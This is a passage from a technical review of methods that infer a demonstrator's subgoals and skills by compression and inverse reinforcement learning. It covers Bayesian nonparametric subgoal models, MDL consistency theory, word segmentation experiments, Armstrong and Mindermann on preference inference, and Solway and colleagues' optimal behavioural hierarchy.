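A Chinese restaurant process serves as the prior for assigning steps to subgoals, so the number of subgoals is not fixed in advance. The probability of the whole explanation is a product of three factors. Their negative logarithms are the numbers of bits needed to encode the subgoals' positions, the subgoal assigned to each step, and the actions given the subgoals. The first is the model length, and the other two make up the message length.

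Michini and How search for good explanations by Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed:

1. For every state in the recordings, compute the value of each action for someone heading there.
2. Assign all steps to a single subgoal.
3. Redraw each subgoal, favouring states that make its steps probable.
4. Redraw the assignment of each step, favouring subgoals that already have many steps and that make this action probable. A step may also start a new subgoal.
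5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

The method considers only states that the demonstrator visited as possible subgoals. This assumes that the demonstrator reached every subgoal, but it keeps the computation manageable because the number of planning problems depends on the amount of data, not the number of repetitions. In simple test problems, the method performed about as well as other inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. It also handled tasks that end where they began, such as a round trip, which the other algorithms cannot learn without modification.

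### Subgoals in the corners

This prior does not depend on the order of the steps. If a person stumbles sideways on the way to the fridge, the model can assign that one step to a different subgoal and the next step to the fridge again. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) point out that this makes it hard for the model to distinguish a noisy demonstration from a real change of intention.

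They also found that the original softmax formula can favor the wrong subgoals. For a short path straight up a grid, it gave high probability to cells along the top wall and in the corners, although one would expect the subgoal to lie somewhere above the path, near the middle. In this model the agent collects the reward again for every time step it spends on the subgoal, and when movements are noisy, it drifts out of a corner less often than out of an open cell. A corner subgoal therefore raises all values and widens the differences between actions, so the softmax formula gives the best actions higher probability, as if the demonstrator were more reliable. This can shorten the code even if the demonstrator has no interest in the corner.

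Šošić and colleagues rescale the values in each state so that the best action always has a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, as in the milk example. They also replace the prior with one in which each step links either to itself or to another step, and the probability of linking to another step falls as the time between the two grows. Linked steps share a subgoal, which makes brief changes of subgoal improbable. A second version links places instead of steps, which suits a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same place.

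To test the time-based version, the researchers recorded eight movement sequences by guiding a KUKA robot arm by hand. They divided the recordings into segments themselves and labelled the end of each segment as a subgoal. The new model's error, the distance between inferred and labelled subgoals, was on average more than 70% lower than that of Michini and How's model. In most recordings, its median error was about one centimetre, the size of a grid cell.

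People gave the demonstrations here, but the standard was a set of labels made by the researchers, who call them somewhat subjective around the switching points. At least one task had markers for the target positions, so its labels probably match what the person was trying to do. The comparison changes the softmax and the prior at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Even a good model often cannot determine exactly where a subgoal is. In one of Michini and How's original tests, the path goes around a wall from the right, and the subgoal could be anywhere in a large area behind the wall. The new model returns a probability distribution over this whole area. Reporting only the most probable cell would suggest a precision that the recording doesn't support.

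### Rewards instead of places

Some behaviour, such as driving in the right-hand lane while avoiding other cars, isn't aimed at reaching any particular state. *Skill Discovery from Multiple Related Demonstrators* (Ranchod, 2017) gives each skill a full reward function, which can express things to avoid as well as goals to reach. Ranchod first published the method with Rosman and Konidaris in 2015. Its prior comes from the beta process model that Fox and colleagues used for motion capture.

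The search also proposes changes to the set of skills, as in that model. After each proposal, the sampler fits a reward function to the segments assigned to each skill and evaluates the proposal using the action values under those rewards. This is slow because each proposal requires solving inverse reinforcement learning problems.

Ranchod first tested the method on programs. In the highway task, one program was trained to hit other cars, a second to keep to the right lane and a third to keep to the left. At each time step, there was a 2% chance of switching to another program. The other simulations also mixed programs with different rewards, and the table compares the structure built into each simulation with the average result.

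| Simulated task | Planted skills | Skills found | Planted switches per demonstration | Switches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Quadcopter flying past hoops | 3 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 9.5 |
| Boat among other boats | 3 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 14.2 |
| Robot arm | 5 | 15.4 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

The method found far too many skills in every task, mostly by splitting a planted skill into several. In the highway task, these skills still earned 97% of the original programs' reward. A version that allowed only single-state subgoals lost points overall and switched 45 times per demonstration. A version with linear movement rules also divided the highway recordings badly, but Ranchod warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the linear rules were not designed for such a task. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether goals are better than movements where both could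 work.

Ranchod says the extra skills appear because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. This explains how duplicates can arise, but not why the criterion keeps them. The penalty for an additional skill may be too small, because the likelihood uses a fitted reward function instead of averaging over alternatives. The sampler for the first two tasks also ran for only 40 minutes at a time, so it may not have reached better solutions.

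In a later experiment, a person made coffee, hot chocolate and mocha by steering a real robot arm from a keyboard. The eight recordings came with labels for the skill the person was using at each moment, such as "move to coffee" or "pour". The skills the method inferred mostly matched the labels, but it split "move to coffee" into one skill with an open hand, for fetching the container, and one with a closed hand, for putting it back. Those are different purposes, so the inferred skills may describe the plan better than the labels do.

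### Judging the rest of the path

The softmax judges each action separately, so a step can appear to lead towards a subgoal even if the next ten steps lead past it. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, by Willibald and Lee, addresses this by comparing the whole recorded path to a possible subgoal with the best path. Because the reward comes only on arrival, the comparison reduces to

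score = γ^(steps taken − steps needed)

where γ, slightly below 1, is the factor by which each step of delay reduces the reward. With γ = 0.95, a person who takes 20 steps to reach a subgoal ten steps away gets a score of 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. A second component groups moments with similar contact forces and distances to objects, and a Chinese restaurant process again leaves the number of skills open.

Willibald and Lee normalise the score over the possible subgoals, whereas a code for actions would have to normalise over the possible actions, so the resulting probability does not give a code length for the actions. Their method shares the prior and the preference for few skills with the compression methods, but its objective is not the number of bits needed to reproduce the recording.

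They compared several methods on one simulated demonstration, in which a robot approaches a box, pushes it off a table, moves on to a turning point and comes back. Michini and How's approach labelled 41.8% of the time steps correctly. It assigned most of the time steps to a subgoal at the end of the recording, because many steps before the turning point also seemed to lead there. The new method reached 89.3%, and clustering by forces and distances, without goals, reached 79.5%.

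In this test, goals helped when combined with other measurements, but the older goal model alone did much worse than clustering without goals. The researchers didn't test the new path score by itself, so its contribution can't be separated from that of the forces and distances.

In one test, a user guided a robot three times through gripping and locking a storage box. The new method labelled 74.9% of the time steps correctly, against 61.5% for a method that detects sudden changes in force and 55.6% for one that approximates the path with straight lines. Labels were judged against a division into five phases, such as tensioning the springs and pushing in the locking pins. The gripper works only if these phases happen in this order, so the user's plan and the mechanics of the gripper lead to the same boundaries. The result therefore shows that the method found the working steps of the task,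 but not whether it detected the user's intentions or only physical regularities. The test also didn't include the goal-free clustering, so it's unknown whether encoding goals improved the result for a human demonstrator.

### When a detour becomes a subgoal

A goal model expects the demonstrator to take the best route on its own map. If the map is wrong, a sensible route can look like a mistake, and the cheapest way to encode it may be to add a subgoal. Suppose the fridge is five cells to the right. With the same values as before, and with 6 bits for the position of any extra subgoal, three paths take the following numbers of bits:

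| Path | Fridge as the only subgoal | With an extra subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Five right | 0.7 | 6.7 or more |
| One up, one down, five right | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| Two up, five right, two down | 16.5 | 9.1 |

The single slip in the second path takes fewer bits to encode as an error than as an extra subgoal. For the third path, adding a false subgoal directly above the fridge saves 7.4 bits, which shortens the description as long as the subgoal's name and the new boundary take less than that. Repetition favors the false subgoal more strongly, because its position is already known if the same detour appears in a second recording. The saving in that recording rises to 13.5 bits, before subtracting the bits needed to name the subgoal.

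The person may have walked around a wet patch on the floor. If the map included the patch, every step would be among the best available, and the extra subgoal would barely shorten the description. But the person may have taken the same steps to look out of the window on the way, in which case the extra subgoal is real.

The result also depends on how competent the demonstrator is assumed to be. If good steps are assumed to be 100 times as probable as bad ones, the single slip takes 7.9 bits to encode as an error and 7.3 bits with an extra subgoal, not counting the bits needed to name that subgoal. Assuming too much competence can therefore lead to a slip being encoded as an intended subgoal.

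In Ranchod's drink-making experiment, the model similarly inserted a stop at the coffee between the cocoa and the sugar in every segmentation, although the labels of what the person was doing included no such stop. The planner searched only a limited number of steps ahead, and Ranchod suggests that the sugar was too far away for it to find. With no reward in range, the planner's best action at the cocoa was to do nothing, so a person who kept moving seemed to have another goal. When a user controlled the robot with the inferred skills, the stop at the coffee turned out to be necessary, because the skill for reaching the sugar didn't work from the cocoa. With the skills, a mocha took 16 commands instead of 336.

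The mapping from goals to movements also commonly lacks rules that apply to only part of a task. For example, someone who passes a clamp along a pipe has to keep it aligned with the pipe, but a planner without this rule predicts the shortest path. Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) explain in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Michini and How's model can represent such a demonstration only with additional subtasks, which increases overfitting. Their own model gives each segment a subgoal and, if needed, constraints, such as staying within a certain distance of the pipe. The planner then considers only movements that satisfy these constraints, so the model needs fewer subtasks.

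The number of constraints must also be limited, because with enough of them any path becomes the best one available. Park and colleagues give each segment either all of its candidate constraints or none, and determine by experiment how tight the constraints should be.

Some errors in the planner's map don't create false subgoals. Ranchod repeated the quadcopter test with a map the program learned from the recordings. This map predicted the next state correctly only 47% of the time, yet the method found 6.1 skills on average, compared with 6.0 using the true map. The learned map may be most accurate in the places the demonstrator visits, where accuracy matters most. But a limited planning depth or a missing rule leads to the same error every time, and a compression method can exploit a consistent error.

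### Did the demonstrator have these goals?

Papers on goal models often describe the inferred goals as the demonstrator's intentions. One common test is whether these goals predict what the demonstrator would do in other situations. Šošić and colleagues ran such a test in randomly generated environments with 100 states and ten actions. The demonstrator was a program that took the best action 90% of the time. Some environments had rewards in only a few states, and others had them in many. Their model predicted good behaviour better than its rivals even in the environments with many rewards, where, as they point out, the assumption of subgoals is false.

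The model could reproduce any fixed rule for choosing actions by giving every state its own subgoal, so it can predict a demonstrator's actions well without matching the demonstrator's goals.

Cockcroft and colleagues applied Ranchod's method to a demonstrator with known goals, in a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. The 5,000 recordings came from a program trained by reinforcement learning, although the abstract refers to human demonstration. In each recording, the program started in a random cell and earned a reward only at a randomly chosen goal cell.

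The method found four skills. After the researchers discarded segments with rare endpoints, the remaining skills ended in or near the hallways. No hallway had a special reward, but every route between rooms passes through one. The shared endpoints thus came from the layout of the rooms and from the filter, even though the method explains behaviour by rewards. Used as options, the skills helped a new agent learn about as fast as hand-designed options did. A person crossing the same rooms might well think of a hallway as a subgoal, but the method would find the same hallways from identical recordings whether or not the person did.

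## When can the shortest description differ from the demonstrator's plan?

Recordings can reveal at most the process that produced the recorded actions. Under the right conditions, choosing the shortest description recovers that process. In *Minimum complexity density estimation*, Barron and Cover (1991) proved that an estimator that picks the distribution with the shortest two-part code from a list of candidates converges to the true distribution as data accumulate. It converges nearly as fast as an estimator that starts with prior knowledge about the true distribution.

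The speed of convergence depends on what they call the index of resolvability. Barron and Cover's published correction (1991) gives it as

R(p) = min over q of [L(q)/n + D(p ‖ q)]

Here p is the true distribution, q is a candidate, L(q) is the number of bits needed to describe q, and n is the number of demonstrations. D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits per demonstration needed when the code assumes q but p is true. Suppose the true skill set takes 100 more bits to describe than a cruder one, and the cruder one needs an extra half bit per demonstration. The cruder set then gives the shorter total until the number of demonstrations reaches 200, after which the true set does.

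To apply this guarantee to a task decomposition, one needs several conditions:

- The true distribution is on the list, or candidates on the list come arbitrarily close to it.
- The demonstrations are independent draws from one distribution. A demonstrator who gets better with practice breaks this condition.
- Different decompositions give the recordings different probabilities, so that the true one is identifiable. Otherwise even perfect knowledge of the distribution leaves the choice open.
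- The search actually finds the shortest description.

The first condition already failed for the motion-capture recordings, where no single linear rule describes jogging. The third is the most troublesome for plans.

The theorem also gives no reason to think that simple decompositions are more often true. Chi and Geman (1998) point out in *On the consistency of minimum complexity nonparametric estimation* that results of this kind do not depend on the actual complexity assigned to each candidate. The estimator would still converge if the description lengths were shuffled among the candidates, because enough data outweigh any fixed number of bits. In a small dataset, the description lengths do affect the outcome, and the theorem gives little assurance that the estimator will choose correctly.

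Even when every condition holds, the guarantee concerns the distribution of the recordings, not the plan, which is one of the causes of the actions. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, judge the principle by how well it compresses data and how accurate its statistical inferences are. Two people may make tea with identical movements, one thinking of "boil the water" and "fill the cup" as separate jobs and the other following a single routine. Their recordings have the same distribution, so no number of recordings can distinguish their plans.

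### When one subtask always follows another

For example, a demonstrator might have three skills, X, Y and Z, each with four actions that take 2 bits apiece to encode. Y always follows X, just as someone might always switch on a kettle after filling it. The data contain 12 XY pairs and 12 Z's in random order.

| Code | Model length | Message length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z, each named without regard to order | 24 | 36 × log₂ 3 ≈ 57 | 81 bits |
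| XY and Z, each named without regard to order | 24 | 24 × 1 = 24 | 48 bits |
| X, Y and Z, with transition probabilities | 24 + transition table | 24 | 48 bits + table |

The first code names a skill 36 times, each time choosing from three equally common skills. Merging X and Y leaves the number of stored actions unchanged but reduces the number of names to 24, each chosen from only two skills. The merged code is 33 bits shorter, although the demonstrator has three skills.

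The third code uses the previous skill to encode the next one. Y always follows X, so naming Y takes no bits. Only the choice between X and Z takes a bit, and the demonstrator makes that choice 24 times. Separating X and Y now adds almost no bits, but the transition table still takes a few, so the version that merges them remains slightly shorter.

Evidence for the boundary appears only if one of the two skills also occurs alone. Suppose the data contain 12 more Y's with no X before them. A code that models transitions needs about 81 bits for the three separate skills, plus the transition table. The merged version now stores Y twice, once inside XY and once by itself, and takes 89 bits. A code that ignores order needs 96 bits for the separate skills, so under that code the merged version is still shorter.

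The general reason is a property of entropy called subadditivity. For two neighbouring segments A and B,

H(A, B) ≤ H(A) + H(B)

Naming A and B as a pair takes fewer bits on average than naming each without regard to the other, unless the two are independent. The difference is their mutual information, I(A; B), so merging saves n × I(A; B) bits over n pairs, while storing the merged pairs takes a fixed number. Given enough data, a code that ignores order will therefore merge any neighbours that depend on each other. More recordings make erroneous merges more certain, because the true distribution is not among the candidates.

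A code with transitions avoids this because H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B | A), where H(B | A) is the number of bits needed to name B once A is known. The two descriptions then have equal message lengths, so the one with the shorter model is shorter overall.

The steps of a plan usually depend on each other, as when people fill a kettle in order to switch it on. LOVE's message length, the number of skills times the entropy of their names, ignores order. LOVE is therefore biased towards merging steps that belong to a fixed sequence. The need to reproduce the actions with a limited set of labels restrains this bias.

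### Words that run together

Speech to small children provides a large, real test of this argument. *A Bayesian framework for word segmentation* (Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson, 2009) tested two Bayesian models on 9,790 utterances addressed to children between 13 and 23 months old. Each utterance was a string of phonemes, or speech sounds, with the word boundaries removed, and the models were used to restore them. Phonemes correspond to a demonstrator's actions, words to skills, and utterances to recorded demonstrations.

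The first model, the unigram model, uses the Chinese restaurant process to draw each word without regard to its neighbours, and it generates each new word phoneme by phoneme. The negative logarithm of a segmentation's probability is thus a description length that covers both the vocabulary and the text.

This model recovered words with an F1 of only 53.8%, counting a word as correct only if both its boundaries were correct. Although 92% of the boundaries it placed were correct, it found only 62% of the true ones. Nearly 30% of its "words" were phrases such as "what's that" and "do you".

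The word counts show why "what's that" becomes a word. "That" makes up 2.4% of all words but 46% of the words after "what's", so naming the pair as a unit takes about 4.3 fewer bits than naming its two parts. The pair occurs 263 times. Once the codes for all the other words are adjusted, merging saves roughly 900 bits, while adding the seven-phoneme word to the vocabulary takes fewer than 60.

Goldwater and colleagues then compared the description lengths of several segmentations, including the true one and those produced by two older systems, Brent's and Venkataraman's.

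| Segmentation | Word F1 | Negative log probability under the unigram model (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the unigram model | 53.8% | 200.6 |
| True words | 100% | 222.4 |
| Brent's system | 68.2% | 231.2 |
| Venkataraman's system | 68.9% | 231.6 |
| Whole utterances as words | – | 393.6 |

The true segmentation gave a description about 11% longer than the model's segmentation did, so a perfect search for the shortest description would not return the true words. The two older systems segmented the text more accurately than the model but produced longer descriptions.

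Brent's and Venkataraman's word segmentation systems were accurate because their searches missed the optimum and happened to stop at segmentations closer to English. Under Brent's model, a segmentation that runs words together has a shorter description than either the true words or his system's output. Venkataraman's model maximises likelihood with no penalty for a large vocabulary, so its best solution is to leave every utterance whole, the equivalent of one skill per demonstration. *Contextual Dependencies in Unsupervised Word Segmentation*, by Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson, reports these comparisons. A method's good score on real boundaries is therefore not necessarily evidence for its criterion.

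Dependence between neighbouring words, rather than a faulty search, accounts for most of the unigram model's errors. Goldwater and colleagues started the search with no boundaries inside utterances, with a boundary after every phoneme and with random boundaries, and the results were virtually the same. They also shuffled all the words in the corpus at random, which makes the model's independence assumption true. Word F1 rose from 53.8% to 95.6%, although the vocabulary, the model and the search were unchanged. The shuffled text meets Barron and Cover's first condition much more closely than the real text does.

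A better model of the words themselves did not cure the problem. In another test, the researchers gave the model the true vocabulary and made any other word extremely improbable. Word F1 reached only 68.2%, and 21% of the units were still phrases. An improbable word incurs its penalty only at its first occurrence, and later uses are as cheap as those of any other word. For demonstrations, this suggests that a more accurate model of each movement would not stop a method from joining movements that usually occur together. (The side-bends that disappeared from the motion-capture decomposition were a different kind of error.)

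A code that takes word order into account helped. The second model, the bigram model, uses a hierarchical Dirichlet process to give each word its own probabilities for the next word.

| Measure | Unigram model | Bigram model |
|---|---|---|
| Word F1 | 53.8% | 72.3% |
| Boundary precision | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Boundary recall | 62.2% | 80.8% |
| Vocabulary F1 | 57.2% | 59.1% |
| Phrases, as a share of the units found | 29.3% | 12.0% |

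In a reimplementation of both models, Hu and Guo (2025), in *Using Context to Improve Word Segmentation*, also found the bigram model better.

Goldwater and colleagues don't give a description length for the true segmentation under the bigram model, so it isn't clear whether the model's remaining errors come from the criterion or from the search. A longer search that concentrated on the most probable solutions shortened the description by about 8%, with negative log probability falling from 199,400 to 182,500, but word F1 stayed at 71.7%.

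The researchers also chose the bigram model's settings by word F1, which requires knowing the correct word boundaries. Someone with unlabelled kitchen recordings couldn't choose settings this way.

Some of the errors may not be real errors, because they are measured against the ordinary division into written words. That division resembles annotated labels more than a speaker's plan, and Goldwater and colleagues note that adults may sometimes treat phrases such as "did you" as single units. But speakers seem unlikely to plan nearly a third of their units as fixed phrases, and this argument would not explain why shuffling the words removed the problem.

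### Splitting, joining and dropping

The shortest description may also do the opposite of merging and place a boundary in the middle of what the demonstrator regards as one subtask. Suppose a demonstrator has two subtasks, "make tea" and "make coffee", of eight actions each, and both begin with the same four actions for boiling water. Storing the two subtasks whole takes 32 bits, while storing the shared beginning once and the two endings separately takes 24. With transition probabilities, both versions need one bit per drink to identify the drink, so splitting saves 8 bits minus the bits needed to store the transition table.

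With a code that ignores order, splitting adds 2 bits to the message for every drink, so from the fifth drink onwards the message is shorter with whole subtasks. The code that prevents unwanted merging thus makes unwanted splitting easier. Both models made the same kind of error on the speech data, treating endings such as the "-ing" in "going" and the plural "-s" as separate words. These fragments made up 2.4% of the units in each model.

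A boundary at a shared part, such as boiling water, is often useful because the robot needs to learn that part only once. The demonstrator might also accept the boundary if asked. But it is there because two subtasks overlap, which can happen even if the demonstrator never thought of the shared part as a goal.

Different intentions can also produce the same actions. A person may open the fridge to get milk or to check whether there is any butter. If both intentions share a label, the code uses one bit after the fridge opens to record whether the person takes the milk. Separate labels move that bit to the moment the fridge opens, so the message length stays the same, but the second label adds an entry to the set of skills. The shortest description therefore uses one label for both intentions, even when the next action reveals which one the person had.

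Encoding goals would not automatically separate the two intentions, because both make the open fridge a sensible subgoal. They differ only in what the person means to do or find out there. If the person looks for butter, finds none and closes the door, the recording may not contain any state that corresponds to the person's purpose.

The shortest description doesn't define separate skills for rare steps, such as turning off the gas, because storing a skill that is used only once takes more bits than it saves. A lossless code still includes the actions in these steps, but may group them with a neighbouring skill.

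On the shuffled speech, where the unigram model's assumption about word order is correct, the model still recovered only 62% of the different words in the vocabulary, although it recovered 97% of word occurrences. Most of its errors involved infrequent words. A method can therefore score well on boundaries while its skill library lacks many of the demonstrator's skills. Collecting more data, the usual remedy, helps with steps that recur but not with a response to an emergency that doesn't recur.

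### Who chooses the code?

In all these cases the outcome depends on the code, and the recordings don't determine which code to use. In the example with the 12 extra Y's, one code could store X, Y and Z and add the rule that Y follows X, which treats X and Y as two subtasks in a fixed order. Another could define XY as a larger skill made of X and Y, which treats them as one subtask with two parts. The rule and the definition each name two skills, which takes 2 × log₂ 3 ≈ 3.2 bits, so the total is about 84 bits either way. Description length therefore gives no reason to prefer either code, but a method that must return a flat list of segments still has to choose between them.

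Grammar methods return a tree, so anyone who wants to know the demonstrator's subtasks still has to decide which level of the tree contains them.

Many methods also multiply one part of the code by a weight. Let w be the weight on the model length. With the extra Y's and a code that ignores order, the two options are

separate skills: 72 + 24w

merged pair, with Y stored again: 57 + 32w

At w = 1, which corresponds to actual bits, the merged version has the lower total, 89 against 96 for the separate skills. At w = 2, the separate skills have the lower total, 120 against 121. Doubling the weight restores a boundary without any new evidence about the demonstrator. The number of skills LAST found also depended on such a weight.

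In a Bayesian model, settings in the prior take the place of an explicit weight. In the unigram speech model, one setting is the probability that a new word ends after any given phoneme. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 makes long words less probable. This reduced the share of phrases among the units to 24%, but the model then cut rare words into fragments of one or two phonemes. Goldwater and colleagues found no single best value, because settings that improved the vocabulary tended to reduce the accuracy of the words in the text. In the bigram model, the most influential setting was the one that controls how probable new word pairs are. Low values led to too many boundaries, and raising the value reduced the number.

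Kolmogorov complexity still depends on the choice of programming language. An experimenter could even design a language in which a favourite decomposition has the one-bit description "0".

### Simplicity and what people want

Even if everyone agreed on a reasonable programming language, the shortest program might not reveal what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person's behaviour into a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into actions and contains all the person's mistakes and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

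Many pairs of planner and reward produce exactly the same behaviour. Some are absurd:

- The planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behaviour, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner maximises the immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner minimises the immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

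Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for short programs does not rule out these absurd pairs. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour can be used to compute it, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each of the three absurd pairs needs only that program plus a few lines of code, for example to return 1 when an action matches the behaviour, so all three are within a small constant of the minimum length.

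A similar argument applies to the reward and planner that a sensible observer would choose. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back adds very little code and leaves the behaviour unchanged. So "wants to avoid the milk and plans as badly as possible" is about as simple as "wants the milk and plans well".

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture. A sensible account of someone's biases has to include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so a particular account contains choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. Simplicity would favour the absurd pairs if the conjecture is true, and would leave them nearly tied with the sensible pair if it is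 false.

One possible reply is that the result depends on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Their proof covers languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, and it is hard to object to that condition without having a particular answer in mind.

A more promising reply is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may contain something like a planner and a reward. People act sensibly in far too many situations for a short program to list every action, so it would probably compute the actions from a smaller set of aims. The second absurd pair would then have the real aims hidden inside its reward function. Compression would therefore be useful for finding the structure, but an observer would still need a rule for deciding which part of the program is the reward, and the length of the whole program doesn't supply one.

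A third reply is that people can read each other's aims and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They think a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, might be sufficient to infer a person's aims.

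The paper is about rewards and does not discuss subtasks, so applying its argument to subtasks is an inference, though a fairly natural one. If a method may choose both the subgoals and the planner, it could make the next state the subgoal at every step and use a planner that looks only one step ahead. It could also use no subgoals and attribute all the behaviour to the planner's habits. A short program could compute either account from the behaviour, but neither resembles a plan.

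This inference applies less strongly to the goal models described earlier, which fix the planner in advance, usually as a softmax, and spell out each subgoal. On an 8 × 8 grid, a subgoal for every step would add 6 bits per step, so the shortest description would not include them all. But that protection comes from assuming that the demonstrator is fairly competent, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. When the assumption is wrong, as with the person who walks around a wet patch missing from the planner's map, a false subgoal can give the shorter description.

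### Compression as an aid to search

There is another justification for compressing demonstrations, which does not involve the demonstrator's intentions. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, ask when a set of skills makes a task easier to learn. They study tasks in which every action has a predictable result and the agent receives a reward only at the goal. One of their measures of difficulty is

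learning difficulty = number of available actions × average length of the shortest solution

Each skill counts as an additional action. With 4 actions and solutions of 12 steps, the difficulty is 48. Adding two skills that shorten solutions to 6 choices reduces it to 36, but adding ten skills that shorten them to 5 raises it to 70. The formula thus penalizes large skill sets, because an agent with more actions has more to try in every state.

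Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much skills can help:

difficulty with skills / difficulty without ≥ (|A₊| log |A₀|) / (|A₀| log |A₊|) × incompressibility

|A₀| is the number of original actions and |A₊| the number after adding skills. Incompressibility is roughly the number of bits that the best code needs for the solutions once skills have replaced stretches of actions, divided by the number needed to write the original solutions out action by action. If the solutions look like random strings, incompressibility is near 1 and skills can hardly help. For some tasks, adding any fixed action sequences at all makes learning harder by this measure.

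From this limit they derive LOVE's objective in a few steps:

1. Choose the skills that make the lower limit as small as possible.
2. Fix the number of skills in advance, which leaves only the entropy of the rewritten solutions to minimise.
3. Treat each solution as a series of independent draws from the skills. The entropy then splits into a part for the length of the solution and a part equal to the average number of skills times the entropy of their names.
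4. Drop the part for the length, which is usually small.

The remainder is LOVE's code length. A second derivation starts from the idea that a task should be as incompressible as possible once the skills have captured its regularities, and it leads to the objective of LEMMA, an earlier algorithm that finds reusable action sequences. LEMMA minimises the average number of skills per solution times log |A₊|, which is the same message length when all actions and skills have codes of equal length.

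The third step makes the assumption that caused the unigram speech model to run words together. Li and colleagues introduce it because a small training set would otherwise make the entropy appear much too low. The approximation is reasonable for that purpose, but it creates the same bias towards merging steps that occur in a fixed order. The derivation also penalises the number of skills, not their length, so it does not supply the missing model length in the usual MDL sense.

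Minimising a lower limit does not guarantee that the difficulty itself falls, so Li and colleagues also ran experiments on two grid worlds, a sliding puzzle and a small Rubik's cube. The third column of the table gives how much experience an agent needed with LOVE's skills, relative to how much it needed without them. In the last column, U, D, L and R are moves and P means "pick up".

| Task | Incompressibility | Experience needed with LOVE's skills | Sequences chosen by LEMMA |
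|---|---|---|---|
| Walk along a cliff | 0.00 | 0.000007 | the whole route |
| Pick up two objects | 0.15 | 0.0002 | PUURRRP, LL, UU, DD |
| 8-puzzle | 0.52 | 0.64 | RD, LDR |
| 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's cube | 0.81 | 0.73 | none |

Skills helped much more in the two most compressible tasks than in the other two, where they helped only a little. This roughly confirms the theory, but there were only four tasks, and the errors were large for the two less compressible ones. The researchers also recorded a ratio of 1 whenever skills failed to improve learning, so the figures can't show whether skills ever slowed it.

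LEMMA's choices show that the most useful skills can differ greatly from the steps of a plan. The cliff task always starts in the same place, so the most useful skill possible is a single sequence that solves the whole task. This gives one skill per demonstration, which compression was supposed to avoid, but for this task it correctly answers the question Li and colleagues ask.

In the task with two objects, the sequence PUURRRP starts by picking up the first object and ends by picking up the second. It crosses the boundary between the subtasks, which falls after the first P by the standard used to score LOVE. The objects stay in fixed positions and only the agent's starting point varies, so the rest of the solution is always the same once the agent has reached the first object. Joining the two parts therefore saves the agent several choices, even though the task is to collect two separate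 objects.

For the Rubik's Cube, LEMMA found no move sequence worth adding as a skill. Its data were the shortest solutions, found by exhaustive search, and these are close to random strings. People usually solve the cube in stages, such as one layer at a time, even though this makes their solutions longer. We therefore can't infer which subgoals people use from the lack of useful skills in the shortest solutions.

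The theory therefore supports using compression to find skills that make search easier. It would also support using compression to find people's plans if people chose subgoals to reduce their own search. In 2014, Solway and colleagues gave an optimality proof related to this idea.

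## Do people's own subgoals minimise description length?

If people divide tasks in the way that gives the shortest code, there is reason to expect that compressing their demonstrations will recover their plans. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) worked out that division for navigation tasks and tested whether people use it.

They begin with a simulated agent that learns by trial and error to cross a grid with four rooms. Ready-made skills for reaching the doorways greatly speed up its learning, but skills for reaching the corners make it learn more slowly than an agent with no skills. People planning a route face a similar problem, because their choice of subgoals can shorten or lengthen the search.

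### One number for code length and search

Solway and colleagues represent an environment as a graph, a set of locations joined by links. The behaviour to explain is the set of shortest trips between all pairs of locations. A candidate decomposition divides the graph into regions and supplies one skill for each way out of a region. On each trip, the traveller chooses either a single step or a skill at each decision. A skill specifies one fixed step from each location, and all trips share these steps.

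The criterion is the marginal likelihood of the decomposition. Every combination of decisions counts as equally probable, and the marginal likelihood is the share of combinations that produce the shortest trips. If the trips settle a decision that has nᵢ possible choices, they leave one choice out of nᵢ, so

P(trips | regions) = 1 / (n₁ × n₂ × …)

description length = log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + …

While a skill is running, the trip-level decisions at the locations along the way have no effect, so they drop out of the sum.

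For example, the town in their first experiment has ten locations with three neighbours each. It consists of two halves of five locations, with a single link between them. The 90 possible trips, counting both directions, take 222 steps in total. If each skill is available throughout its region, three ways of dividing the town compare as follows:

| Regions | Bits for trip-level decisions | Bits for the skills | Total | Typical number of guesses |
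|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole town | 222 × log₂ 3 ≈ 351.9 | 0 | 351.9 | 15 |
| Two halves | 162 × log₂ 4 = 324.0 | 10 × log₂ 3 ≈ 15.8 | 339.8 | 13 |
| Ten single locations | 222 × log₂ 6 ≈ 573.9 | 30 × log₂ 3 ≈ 47.5 | 621.4 | 36 |

Splitting the ten locations into two halves lets a single choice of skill cover all the steps up to and across the link, which reduces the number of trip-level decisions from 222 to 162. Each decision now has four choices instead of three, and the skills take 15.8 bits to encode, but the total code length still falls. Ten single-location regions, which are equivalent to one skill per action, give the longest code.

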